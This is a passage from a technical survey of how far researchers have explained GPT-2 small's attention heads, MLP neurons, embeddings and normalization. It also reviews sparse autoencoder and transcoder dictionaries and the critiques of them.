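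HeadVis describes a case of such a cause that the attention pattern and the words alone would not have revealed. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to places that don't belong with the others. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one is foreign. The head attended most to the foreign city from the country's name 98% of the time. But in an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The team traced this to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and stored information about Zambia at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Many of the head's examples on ordinary text are still unclear.

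### How many heads have an explanation

Kissane and colleagues list 43 notable heads with possible roles. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits include 31 heads, 14 of which are also on that list. This gives 60 heads with some published role, which can be divided from the other 84 as follows:

| Evidence | Heads |
| --- | --- |
| An account that covers most of the head's direct effect on general text | 1 |
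| Only a label, or a role tested on narrow tasks | 59 |
| Neither | 84 |

Only head 10.7 is in the top row. It holds about 0.16% of the model's parameters. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 come closest to qualifying, because Kissane and colleagues tested their attention on ordinary text, but those tests don't measure how much of either head's effect is due to induction.

The 59 labels vary widely in quality. Some rest on careful experiments with one kind of sentence, while others come from a quick look at ten features. The list even includes head 7.5, which the paper calls "highly polysemantic". Krzyzanowski also kept brief notes on every head, so a reader who accepts any description as a label could move many of the 84 heads in the last group into the middle row.

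## The MLP layers, embeddings and normalization

The MLPs and embeddings hold over three quarters of GPT-2 small's parameters. The normalization steps hold very few, but they rescale the input to every block. Researchers understand these parts less well than the attention heads. Serious attempts to explain some of them have failed. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to explain the others, so the lack of an explanation for those is much weaker evidence that none exists.

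### What one neuron does

An MLP neuron takes the dot product of the normalized stream vector and its input weights, then adds a bias to get a number, z. It multiplies its output weights by GELU(z) and adds the result to the stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) follows earlier researchers in calling the input weights a key and the output weights a value, as in a memory that returns a value when the input matches its key.

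GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An input of 3 gives almost exactly 3, and an input of −3 gives about −0.004. But an input of −1 gives about −0.16, so a neuron that seems to be off often still adds a small negative multiple of its output vector. Each of these contributions is small, but they can add up across the 3,072 neurons in each layer.

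The arithmetic is completely known, but we still have to explain which pattern the key detects and how the value affects the model's predictions. Labels are usually based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, which show only the top of its range. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined neuron 2123 in GPT-2 small's last layer on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Its activation exceeds 0.1 in size on 70.9% of tokens but exceeds 1 on only 11.3%. The strongest examples all come from that 11.3%, so they leave out about five sixths of the tokens on which the neuron is active.

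Texts that strongly activate a neuron also don't show what it does to the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that activate far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970". Their output weights make years less likely, though someone who saw only those texts would probably conclude that the neurons predict years. The researchers suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain.

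### Neurons that recur in retrained models

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that a neuron is more likely to have a single clear role if networks trained from different random starting points all develop it. They compared five replications of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, none of which has OpenAI's original weights.

For each neuron in one model, the team measured how closely its activations correlate with those of every neuron in another model over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match. Among thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so the team repeated the search with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

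excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In the small model, 4.16% of neurons (about 1,500) were universal, compared with 1.23% in the medium one. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, had only 1.26%, so size can't be the whole explanation.

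The universal neurons mostly had clear roles, and the team sorted many of them into families. Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers.

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are most common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
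| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The position in the text, regardless of content | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical text | Not reported |

Gurnee and colleagues also found that many neurons in the second half of the model raise the logits of a related set of tokens. Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of such a set become more common. Other neurons make particular attention heads attend more to the first token. The typical head in the medium model writes about a nineteenth as much from that token as from others, so these neurons partly explain why those heads are sometimes idle, though the team demonstrated this effect for only a handful of neurons.

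Over 95% of the small model's neurons are not universal. Their inputs to GELU typically follow a bell curve, without the rare high values expected of a neuron that detects a single thing. Some may still have clear roles that other models implement differently, but the team takes the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are usually the wrong unit of explanation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and others that circuits are sparse in terms of neurons, so one task may need only a few. These results are compatible, because a neuron can be essential to one task and have different roles in others.

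### The last MLP

Balogh's single-author preprint gives the most ambitious account of a whole MLP layer in GPT-2 small, describing 27 neurons in the last layer. Neuron 2123 activates strongly when the model is very uncertain about the next token, for instance after a fragment of a word. Four other neurons are nearly always active with it, and the five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Ten more lower the scores of wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks. The remaining seven, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, tend to be active together when the text is predictable.

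Balogh writes this up as pseudocode but acknowledges that it describes which neurons are active together, not what causes what. Setting neuron 2123 to zero has almost no effect, and removing all 20 named neurons outside the consensus group raises the loss by only about 0.02. The 27 named neurons make up less than 1% of the layer, and Balogh found the rest too entangled to interpret one by one.

More surprisingly, the layer slightly lowers the average probability of the correct token when at least five consensus neurons are active, which is about 89% of the time. Balogh suggests skipping the layer when all seven are active, but leaves the overall effect of skipping it to future work. Training minimizes the loss, which heavily penalizes very low probabilities, so the layer could still be useful if it prevents a few terrible predictions while making many good ones slightly worse.

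The preprint also reports that no other layer has a comparable structure. This is weak evidence because the automatic search missed the tightly linked group in the last layer, which Balogh already knew about.

### Labels written by GPT-4

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to automate the labelling of neurons. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment is now old, and the model is twelve times the size of GPT-2 small, but it is still the best-known attempt to label every neuron in a language model. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the method in three steps:

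1. GPT-4 reads passages of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token.
3. The team compares these predictions with the real activations to score the explanation.

Suppose a neuron activates on years and GPT-4's explanation is "numbers". The simulated neuron would also activate on prices and page numbers, and this mismatch would lower the score.

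OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than human-written ones. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Even a score of 0.8 means only that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The explanation also leaves out the neuron's effects. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops might predict a capital letter or help count sentences.

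*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied stricter tests to the same labels. It checked whether a neuron activates on every text that fits its label and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Language models have improved greatly since then. But there seem to be no published scores from 2025 or 2026 for labels of GPT-2's neurons, so it's unclear how much better newer models would do. Much of the labelling effort has moved from neurons to the entries of sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing these entries, lets users request labels from newer models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. One entry for an MLP layer of GPT-2 small has a label from GPT-4 Turbo about transitions in a scene or narrative. Another label,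 uploaded by a user, is about events that open, end, or go well or badly. The site shows no score for either label.

### Why facts are hard to trace

An attempt to explain how models recall facts failed more thoroughly. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, which has over 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They chose facts because they expected heavy superposition, since a model benefits from storing as many facts as possible.

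Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine them. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it does roughly the following:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined names into a vector from which a simple linear calculation can read the sport.
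3. Later attention heads move the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team simplified the model until only five MLP layers were left to map athletes' names to their sports. This smaller network still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, but the team couldn't explain how its roughly 50,000 neurons produced the answers.

They tested several explanations. The simplest was that each neuron directly detects combinations of names and outputs the matching sport. But the neurons that output the sport were already receiving input that depended on the full name, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining. Another explanation was that the first few MLPs turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later MLPs look up. The sport should then be impossible to read from the intermediate codes, but it became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next, which rules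 out the strict version of this idea. A looser version might be partly true, but the team found it very hard to confirm or refute.

They stopped after six or seven person-months of work. They think the problem may lie in memorization itself. Modular addition has a rule that a network can exploit, but knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help it infer that George Brett plays baseball. Training would therefore not favor a tidy arrangement of such facts over a tangled one.

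They recommend treating these MLPs as a lookup table, as researchers already treat the token embeddings, and studying how the rest of the model uses the results. This is sensible for many purposes, and a table might even count as a complete explanation, since a person can look up any entry. But someone would have to list everything the model has stored about every name. The team admits that it is hard to check that such a list is complete without understanding the mechanism. One could still measure how much of the loss the list recovers.

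The team counted the failure as evidence against reverse engineering everything in a model, but this was one team's attempt on one kind of fact. They didn't try sparse autoencoders, though they doubted these would help. The 1,500 athletes were also few compared with the 50,000 neurons. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, which is much smaller and presumably stores fewer facts.

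Researchers also disagree about where models store facts. Meng, in *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, concludes that recall is a sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights. Researchers can test such a claim by trying to change a fact through edits to the weights that seem to contain it. But Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments in which edits elsewhere in the model also changed the fact, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the fact was stored.

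For each of 20 facts, Balogh removed the 20 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small that a common method identified as most important. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, so these neurons probably don't store the facts, though earlier layers might. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms that each add to the score of the right answer, so an explanation that covers only one of them would be incomplete.

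In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms of fact storage were still unclear. They built MLPs to hold chosen facts instead of searching for facts in trained ones. Like ARC's handmade networks, these MLPs can show how a network could do the task but not how a trained model does it.

### Layer 0 by hand

In *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1*, one researcher tried to work through GPT-2 small from the beginning. The analysis relies on the weights and avoids example texts, because patterns in examples may not hold for other inputs.

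The position embeddings are the best explained of these components. About 55 of their 768 coordinates hold nearly all the information about position. As the position increases, some of these coordinates change linearly, while others rise and fall about once every 512 tokens. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes the resulting shape, which combines a straight line with a circle. The helix would wind twice over the model's 1,024 positions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found clear patterns in three further dimensions, so a three-dimensional helix is a simplification.

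It is unclear why training produces this shape. The researcher suspects that it protects positional information from dropout's random deletions and from changes in scale during normalization. Gibson (2025) found that the length of the position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests a related explanation.

The model also keeps position mostly separate from word identity. Deleting position information from all but the 60 most relevant coordinates hardly changed the loss, and deleting token information from the 30 or so most position-heavy coordinates lowered it slightly. Training probably couldn't have made this improvement, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for input and output, and the edit changed only the input. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) also found that the two kinds of information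 are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2. The separation isn't exact, and *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) cites a proof that position codes added to word embeddings are not generally orthogonal to them.

The token embeddings are harder to summarize. Adding the difference between "houses" and "house" to "car" leads to "cars", but a similar addition to "king" doesn't quite lead to "queen". The researcher found many such relationships but no complete set of meaningful directions.

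The researcher then examined the twelve attention heads in layer 0. Most favour recent tokens, because their attention scores rise steadily with position. Heads 3, 4, 6 and 7 attend to the earlier part of an unfinished word, and heads 1, 5 and 10 attend to earlier copies of the current token. This fits the indirect-object circuit, where heads 0.1 and 0.10 detect the repeated name. Heads 0, 2, 8 and perhaps 11 attend to context. For example, "Aber" could begin "Abercrombie" or "Aberforth", and head 2 attends to words that would show which is meant. The role of head 9 is unclear. The researcher did not measure how well the model would work if the heads did only these things.

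The write-up ends before the first MLP, and no second part seems to have followed. Other researchers often treat this MLP as an extension of the token embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output, so a token's embedding has to serve both as an input and as a possible prediction. The first MLP can add information that is useful only for input. The many unigram neurons in the first layers support this view. A word like "on" can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some groups of neurons respond differently to these variants. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output.

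The term "extended embedding" describes the layer's role but not its contents. Listing all the layer's possible inputs is impossible because attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens. Without attention, there would be about 51 million inputs, one for each combination of token and position, and a computer could list them all. There seems to be no published attempt to explain all 3,072 neurons.

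### Normalization

The scale in layer normalization depends on everything in the residual stream. The layer-0 project replaced this scale with an average, which made the attention scores in one example too low by 0.5 to 1. This error matters little in attention, where only differences between scores count, but an MLP neuron's output depends on the actual value of its input.

The model also seems to use normalization to adjust its confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because it writes in a direction that the unembedding maps close to zero. Its output increases the standard deviation of the residual vector, so normalization shrinks the rest of the vector and brings the logits closer together. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which makes the first about seven times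 as likely as the second. If the standard deviation doubles, the logits become 2 and 1, and the ratio falls to less than three. The neuron can therefore make the model less confident without changing which token is most likely.

Another neuron in the same model writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident. The small model has an even clearer pair of such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues showed these effects by fixing the neurons at chosen values. They also found cases where increasing the first neuron's activation made the model more confident, so the account is incomplete.

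Removing normalization would avoid these complications. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model with a small increase in loss. For GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by 0.03, which corresponds to about 3% less probability for the correct token. The neurons that adjust confidence are inactive in the modified models. These models may be easier to explain, but an explanation of them would not fully apply to the original GPT-2 small, which uses normalization to adjust its confidence.

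### Failed attempts and missing ones

The table separates parts that researchers have tried and failed to explain from parts that nobody seems to have studied in full.

| Part | Best account | What is missing | Attempts so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token embeddings | Some directions match relationships such as singular and plural | A complete set of meaningful directions | One researcher looked and did not find one |
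| Position embeddings | A helix, mostly in about 55 coordinates | Why it has this shape, and how later layers use it | Largely successful as a description |
| First MLP | An extension of the token embeddings | What most of its neurons add | No full attempt known |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 10 | Families of universal neurons, and a role in the greater-than circuit | The role of most neurons on ordinary text | No full neuron-by-neuron attempt known |
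| Last MLP | 27 named neurons | The other 3,045, and what causes the pattern | One attempt, which left most of the layer unexplained |
| Labels for all neurons | GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL | Accurate labels for most neurons | Mostly failed in 2023; no newer scores known |
| Factual recall | Early MLPs act as a lookup table | How the neurons carry out the lookup | Failed in Pythia 2.8B; no equivalent attempt known in GPT-2 small |
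| Normalization | An exact formula, which some neurons use to adjust confidence | A simple account of how it changes each component's effect | Removed from modified models, but not explained in full in the original |

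## Feature dictionaries for the whole model

Most neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several roles, which makes them awkward units for explaining the model. If the model stores its features in superposition, directions that span many neurons would be better units. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of them from the model's activations. The method works without a list of tasks and covers a whole layer at once, including parts that nobody has studied individually. By early 2024, researchers had trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small's residual stream and attention output at every layer.

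### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Each entry j has a direction e_j that detects it and a direction d_j that stands for it in the sum:

strength z_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

reconstruction x′ = the sum over all entries of z_j · d_j, plus a constant

Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, record x at millions of positions, and adjust the dictionary to minimize

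loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (the sum of all z_j)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds to the loss for every active entry, so most strengths end up at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Neither term measures whether anyone can understand the result. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active entry, by having an entry for each possible vector. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model. Reconstruction is also easy with close to 768 active entries, because the stream has only 768 dimensions. Researchers hope that between these extremes, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately with few active entries will use the same features as the model.

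As a side effect, the sparsity penalty shrinks all the strengths towards zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths at each position, a design called TopK. Some entries, called dead, stop activating altogether during training. Others are active on more than one token in a hundred. These dense entries greatly improve the reconstruction, but people usually can't interpret them.

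### Judging an entry

A typical entry on Neuronpedia is number 14,879 in a dictionary for the stream entering layer 6. It is active on about one token in 4,000 and raises the scores of "quarters", "liner", "hunter" and "butt", all of which can follow "head" to make a longer word. GPT-3.5 labelled the entry "specific directions or instructions indicated by the word 'head'", while GPT-4o mini labelled it as instances of "head" in various contexts. The second label seems better, but neither describes the entry's effect on the prediction of the next token.

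Kissane and colleagues counted an entry as interpretable if they could see a common pattern in the texts that activate it, strongly or weakly, and in the tokens it makes more likely. They tested a few entries much more thoroughly. One, in a two-layer model, is supposed to activate when a token that was previously followed by "board" appears again. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where this happened but the entry was inactive, and checked them all by hand. In many of them, another continuation was a better guess than "board".

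Without such checks, a label can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention an entry that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would score well on tests that reward covering the entry's activations, even though the entry is inactive for most uses of "stop". To detect this problem, they automatically generated a simple token pattern for each entry, then measured how often the pattern's predictions of activity were right and what share of the real activations it covered. For one entry in their examples, the figures were 97% and 56%. For another, they were 6% and 5%.

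### Dictionaries for every layer

The most widely used set for the residual stream comes from Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). It has twelve dictionaries of 24,576 entries each, 32 times the width of the stream. Each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens. The table compares four of them with the attention dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues used to inspect every head. Their earlier write-up, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), reports the share of dead entries. "Active" means the average number of active entries per token. GPT-2 small's normal loss on the same text is about 3.3.

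| Layer | Stream: active | Stream: loss with the reconstruction | Attention: active | Attention: loss recovered | Attention: live entries judged interpretable | Attention: dead entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 3.33 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 49% |
| 4 | 33 | 3.44 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 5% |
| 8 | 65 | 3.45 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 37% |
| 11 | 59 | 3.57 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 84% |

At a loss of 3.57, the correct token typically gets about 24% less probability than it does in the original model, even though the stream reconstructions look close. Each figure comes from replacing a single layer, and replacing several at once would presumably make the errors accumulate.

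On average, Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of the live attention entries interpretable. They inspected only 30 per layer, so a result of 80% for one layer is compatible with a true share of about 63% to 90%. They also warn that human judgement may be flawed.

Many attention entries matched known mechanisms, including induction, name-moving, copy suppression and the continuation of number sequences. Others were new, such as an entry in layer 9 that completes phrases like "two and a half". This is surprising because recognizing a fixed phrase seems like a task for an MLP. The team acknowledges that it may have noticed the familiar types more easily because it expected to find them.

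With the attention dictionaries from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Bloom's for the residual stream and OpenAI's for the MLPs, each kind of activation in the model would have a dictionary. A commenter on the paper said researchers would then have "covered pretty much the whole model". But Bloom had not yet analysed the residual stream entries extensively. The twelve residual stream dictionaries contain almost 295,000 entries, and many probably describe the same information at different layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* notes that separate dictionaries make it hard to follow information through the model, so it trains a single dictionary on all layers at once. It finds entries that are active at several layers.

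Gao and colleagues came closer to testing whether explanations of the entries can replace the model's own computation. In dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they replaced each entry's true strength with the value predicted by its token pattern, then ran the rest of the model on the result. The predictions were better than word pairs alone could give, and they improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. Beating word pairs is a weak test, but the token patterns were also very simple, and explanations written by a current language model might predict the strengths considerably better.

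### Transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder addresses this for the MLPs. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output, so its entries substitute for the layer's neurons. Entry j detects the direction e_j in the stream and writes the direction d_j back to it.

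This makes it possible to calculate how entries in different layers affect each other. Ignoring normalization, an entry i in an early layer directly contributes

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the input of an entry j in a later layer. The part in brackets depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all texts. The strength z_i depends on the prompt and determines whether the connection matters there. Entries can also affect each other through an attention head. The calculation then takes the head's attention pattern as given, so the question of why the head attends where it does remains open.

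Researchers have trained transcoders for all twelve MLPs of GPT-2 small and used them to revisit the greater-than circuit, in which four MLPs favour end years later than the start year. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders.

The cross-layer transcoder is a newer version whose entries read from one layer and write to that layer and every later one. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained one on GPT-2 small with 589,824 entries, of which 79 were active on average. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2 small kept its top prediction 59% of the time when the transcoder replaced every MLP.

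The team then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined the entries with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers. Some of them were:

- an entry in layer 8 that favours late years, especially those above 60, but does so almost regardless of the start year, so that it can favour 62 after 90
- an entry that is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favours end years from about 10 to 30
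- an entry that is active only for the start year 11 and favours numbers close to 11
- an entry that does the opposite of the task, favouring small numbers when the start year is below 27
- an entry that favours even end years after odd start years, and in other texts activates just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons"

Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that follow the start year more consistently, and Goodfire describes its results as somewhat less clean. The narrow entries resemble a lookup table, one of the mechanisms Hanna and colleagues had considered. But they may also come from the method, since a sparse dictionary can break one smooth comparison into many special cases. Goodfire chose the entries from a single prompt and hand-picked the clearest, so a search over many start years might give a tidier result. It also found that the texts that most activate an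 entry often suggest a different role from the entry's measured effect on the years, for reasons that are unclear.

The transcoder's advantage was speed, since it pointed to relevant parts of the model without the task-specific experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed.

### The part the dictionary misses

When researchers trace circuits on a particular prompt, they usually add back the reconstruction error so that the model behaves exactly as before. The graph then contains "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder missed. Part of the computation may run through these nodes, which nobody has interpreted.

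A natural response is to train larger dictionaries until the error disappears. Gao and colleagues found that it falls in a regular way as dictionaries grow, but that their formula fits much better with a constant term that never shrinks. For GPT-4, they estimate this term as

lowest possible error = e^(−1.32 − 0.085 × log k)

where k is the number of active entries and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. With k = 128, even an unlimited dictionary would leave an error of about 0.18. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, and the team doesn't know what the remainder consists of. It could be noise, which wouldn't need an explanation, or a kind of structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

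The same paper shows that a small reconstruction error can make a model much worse. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Yet the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which treats zero ablation as 0%. The 10% figure also overstates how much of the model is understood, because it includes the effect of every entry, whether or not anyone can interpret it. The team says that a large fraction of the activations it sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

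Later results are hard to compare with the 10% figure. Goodfire's 59% comes from a harder test, since it covers all the MLPs at once, but the model is far smaller and the result can't be converted into compute. Other recent work reports how much of the activations' variance a dictionary reconstructs, or how well its entries do on standard tests. The 10% figure is now over two years old and may understate what current dictionaries can do.

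### Whether the entries are the model's own features

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the dictionary uses the same units as the model. One reason for doubt is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate entries have a total strength of 2, but a single entry pointing halfway between them can represent the same sum with a strength of √2, or about 1.4, and so incurs a smaller penalty. If the dictionary is large enough, training will tend to create entries for common combinations.

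The attention dictionaries for GPT-2 small can split one behavior into many entries. In layer 6, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* found 158 entries that come mostly from the induction head 6.9, and 117 of them passed a test for predicting one particular token by induction. A person would probably describe all 117 with one rule: copy whatever token followed the current one last time. The 117 labels may all be correct, but the full list is longer than the rule and doesn't contain it.

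Researchers also choose the number of entries before training, so it is weak evidence of how many features GPT-2 small has. They have used 12,288, 24,576 and 131,072 entries for a single point in the stream. Repeating the training may also produce different entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the results depended heavily on the settings and the random starting point. It also cites work on feature absorption, where a specific entry takes over part of a general entry's role, so the general entry is unexpectedly inactive in some cases it seems to cover.

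Features that vary around a circle pose a different problem, because a dictionary can reconstruct them well without showing how the network uses them. The modular addition network described earlier places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, and GPT-2 small's position embeddings form a helix. Goodfire also cites Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that language models represent numbers on a helix. A dictionary can cover a circle with twelve entries, like the hours on a clock. Even if only one entry is active at a time, it points within 15 degrees of the true position, so it captures at least 93% of the squared length. Each entry would have a clear label such as "about three o'clock", but nobody could tell from the labels that the modular addition network adds by rotating.

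The indirect-object task offers a more direct test because researchers already know some of the variables involved. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary from three of them: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order in which the two appear. The entry for "the indirect object is Mary", for example, is

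average activation when it is Mary − average activation over all prompts

Makelov and colleagues then compared sparse autoencoders with the reference. Some newer types let them edit the variables about as effectively, but these had been trained on prompts for this one task, and a complete explanation would need dictionaries trained on general text. The researchers also saw two tendencies that could make such dictionaries less complete or harder to interpret. The autoencoders split what seem to be single concepts into too many features. They also favoured features with a large magnitude, so a dictionary can miss a small feature even if the model uses it.

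Dictionary entries don't make the explanation of this task short, either. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained GPT-2 small further on ordinary text, then fitted a dictionary to the stream entering layer 8. On indirect-object prompts, 1,612 entries were active at the relevant positions. By an approximate measure, 48 of them accounted for half of their total influence on the answer, and 343 accounted for 90%. These entries are all at a single point in the model, whereas the original circuit has 26 heads in total.

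Elimadi also trained a second copy of the model to resist small disturbances to its input. This copy's activations were easier to reconstruct, and it needed only 276 dictionary entries to reach 90%. Whether its circuit of heads and MLPs was also smaller depended on how faithful the circuit had to be. At 95% faithfulness, the second copy needed 2,000 connections and the ordinary model needed 16,000, about half of all its connections. At 85%, both needed 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer. At least in this single-author study, needing fewer dictionary entries was an unreliable sign of simpler computation.

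### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They first made artificial activations from known features, so that the correct dictionary was known. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries.

When all the features were equally common, three of the types reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 out of 3,200), while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a problem for enumerative safety, the hope of checking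 a complete list of features for dangerous ones, because a dangerous feature might be active very rarely.

For the second test, they used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two larger language models. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped versions. One had random directions d_j that stayed fixed during training, and another had random, fixed detectors e_j. In the third, each d_j could move, but only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The headline results, which seem to come from the third version, were:

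| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can change the detectors freely. The near-tie therefore doesn't prove that ordinary entries are meaningless. But a cosine of 0.6 is below the 0.8 needed to count as finding a feature in the artificial test. If such entries score almost as well as ordinary ones, high scores are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

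Korznikov and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 small, but the evidence for its dictionaries is similar. It is mainly good reconstructions and entries that look interpretable, so nobody can be confident that random baselines would do much worse on GPT-2 small.

### What defenders answer

Defenders can point to some evidence that doesn't depend on these scores. The attention dictionaries picked out heads that other researchers had identified by other means, such as 9.6 and 9.9 for moving names and 10.7 for copy suppression. The dictionaries also led Kissane and colleagues to correct the account of the position signal in the indirect-object circuit, a correction they confirmed by changing the prompts. Dictionaries with the wrong entries would be unlikely to give such results often.

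Gao and colleagues treat the remaining problems as technical. Most of their measures of quality improved as dictionaries grew, and they think better methods and greater scale could deal with entries that still lack a single meaning. TopK's success on the simpler artificial data gives this view some support, because it shows that a change in design can make a large difference. But TopK reached only 43% on the more realistic data, so even that design still needs much improvement.

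Bloom defends dictionaries as valuable long before they amount to an explanation. He compares sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing, which doesn't cure diseases by itself but has led to treatments that nobody would have found without it. This is a good argument for building dictionaries, though in making it he concedes that they are a starting point. Bloom also uses the comparison to explain why the lost performance matters. If biologists couldn't put sequenced DNA back into a bacterium because the sequencer was too unreliable, they wouldn't be sure that it was working.

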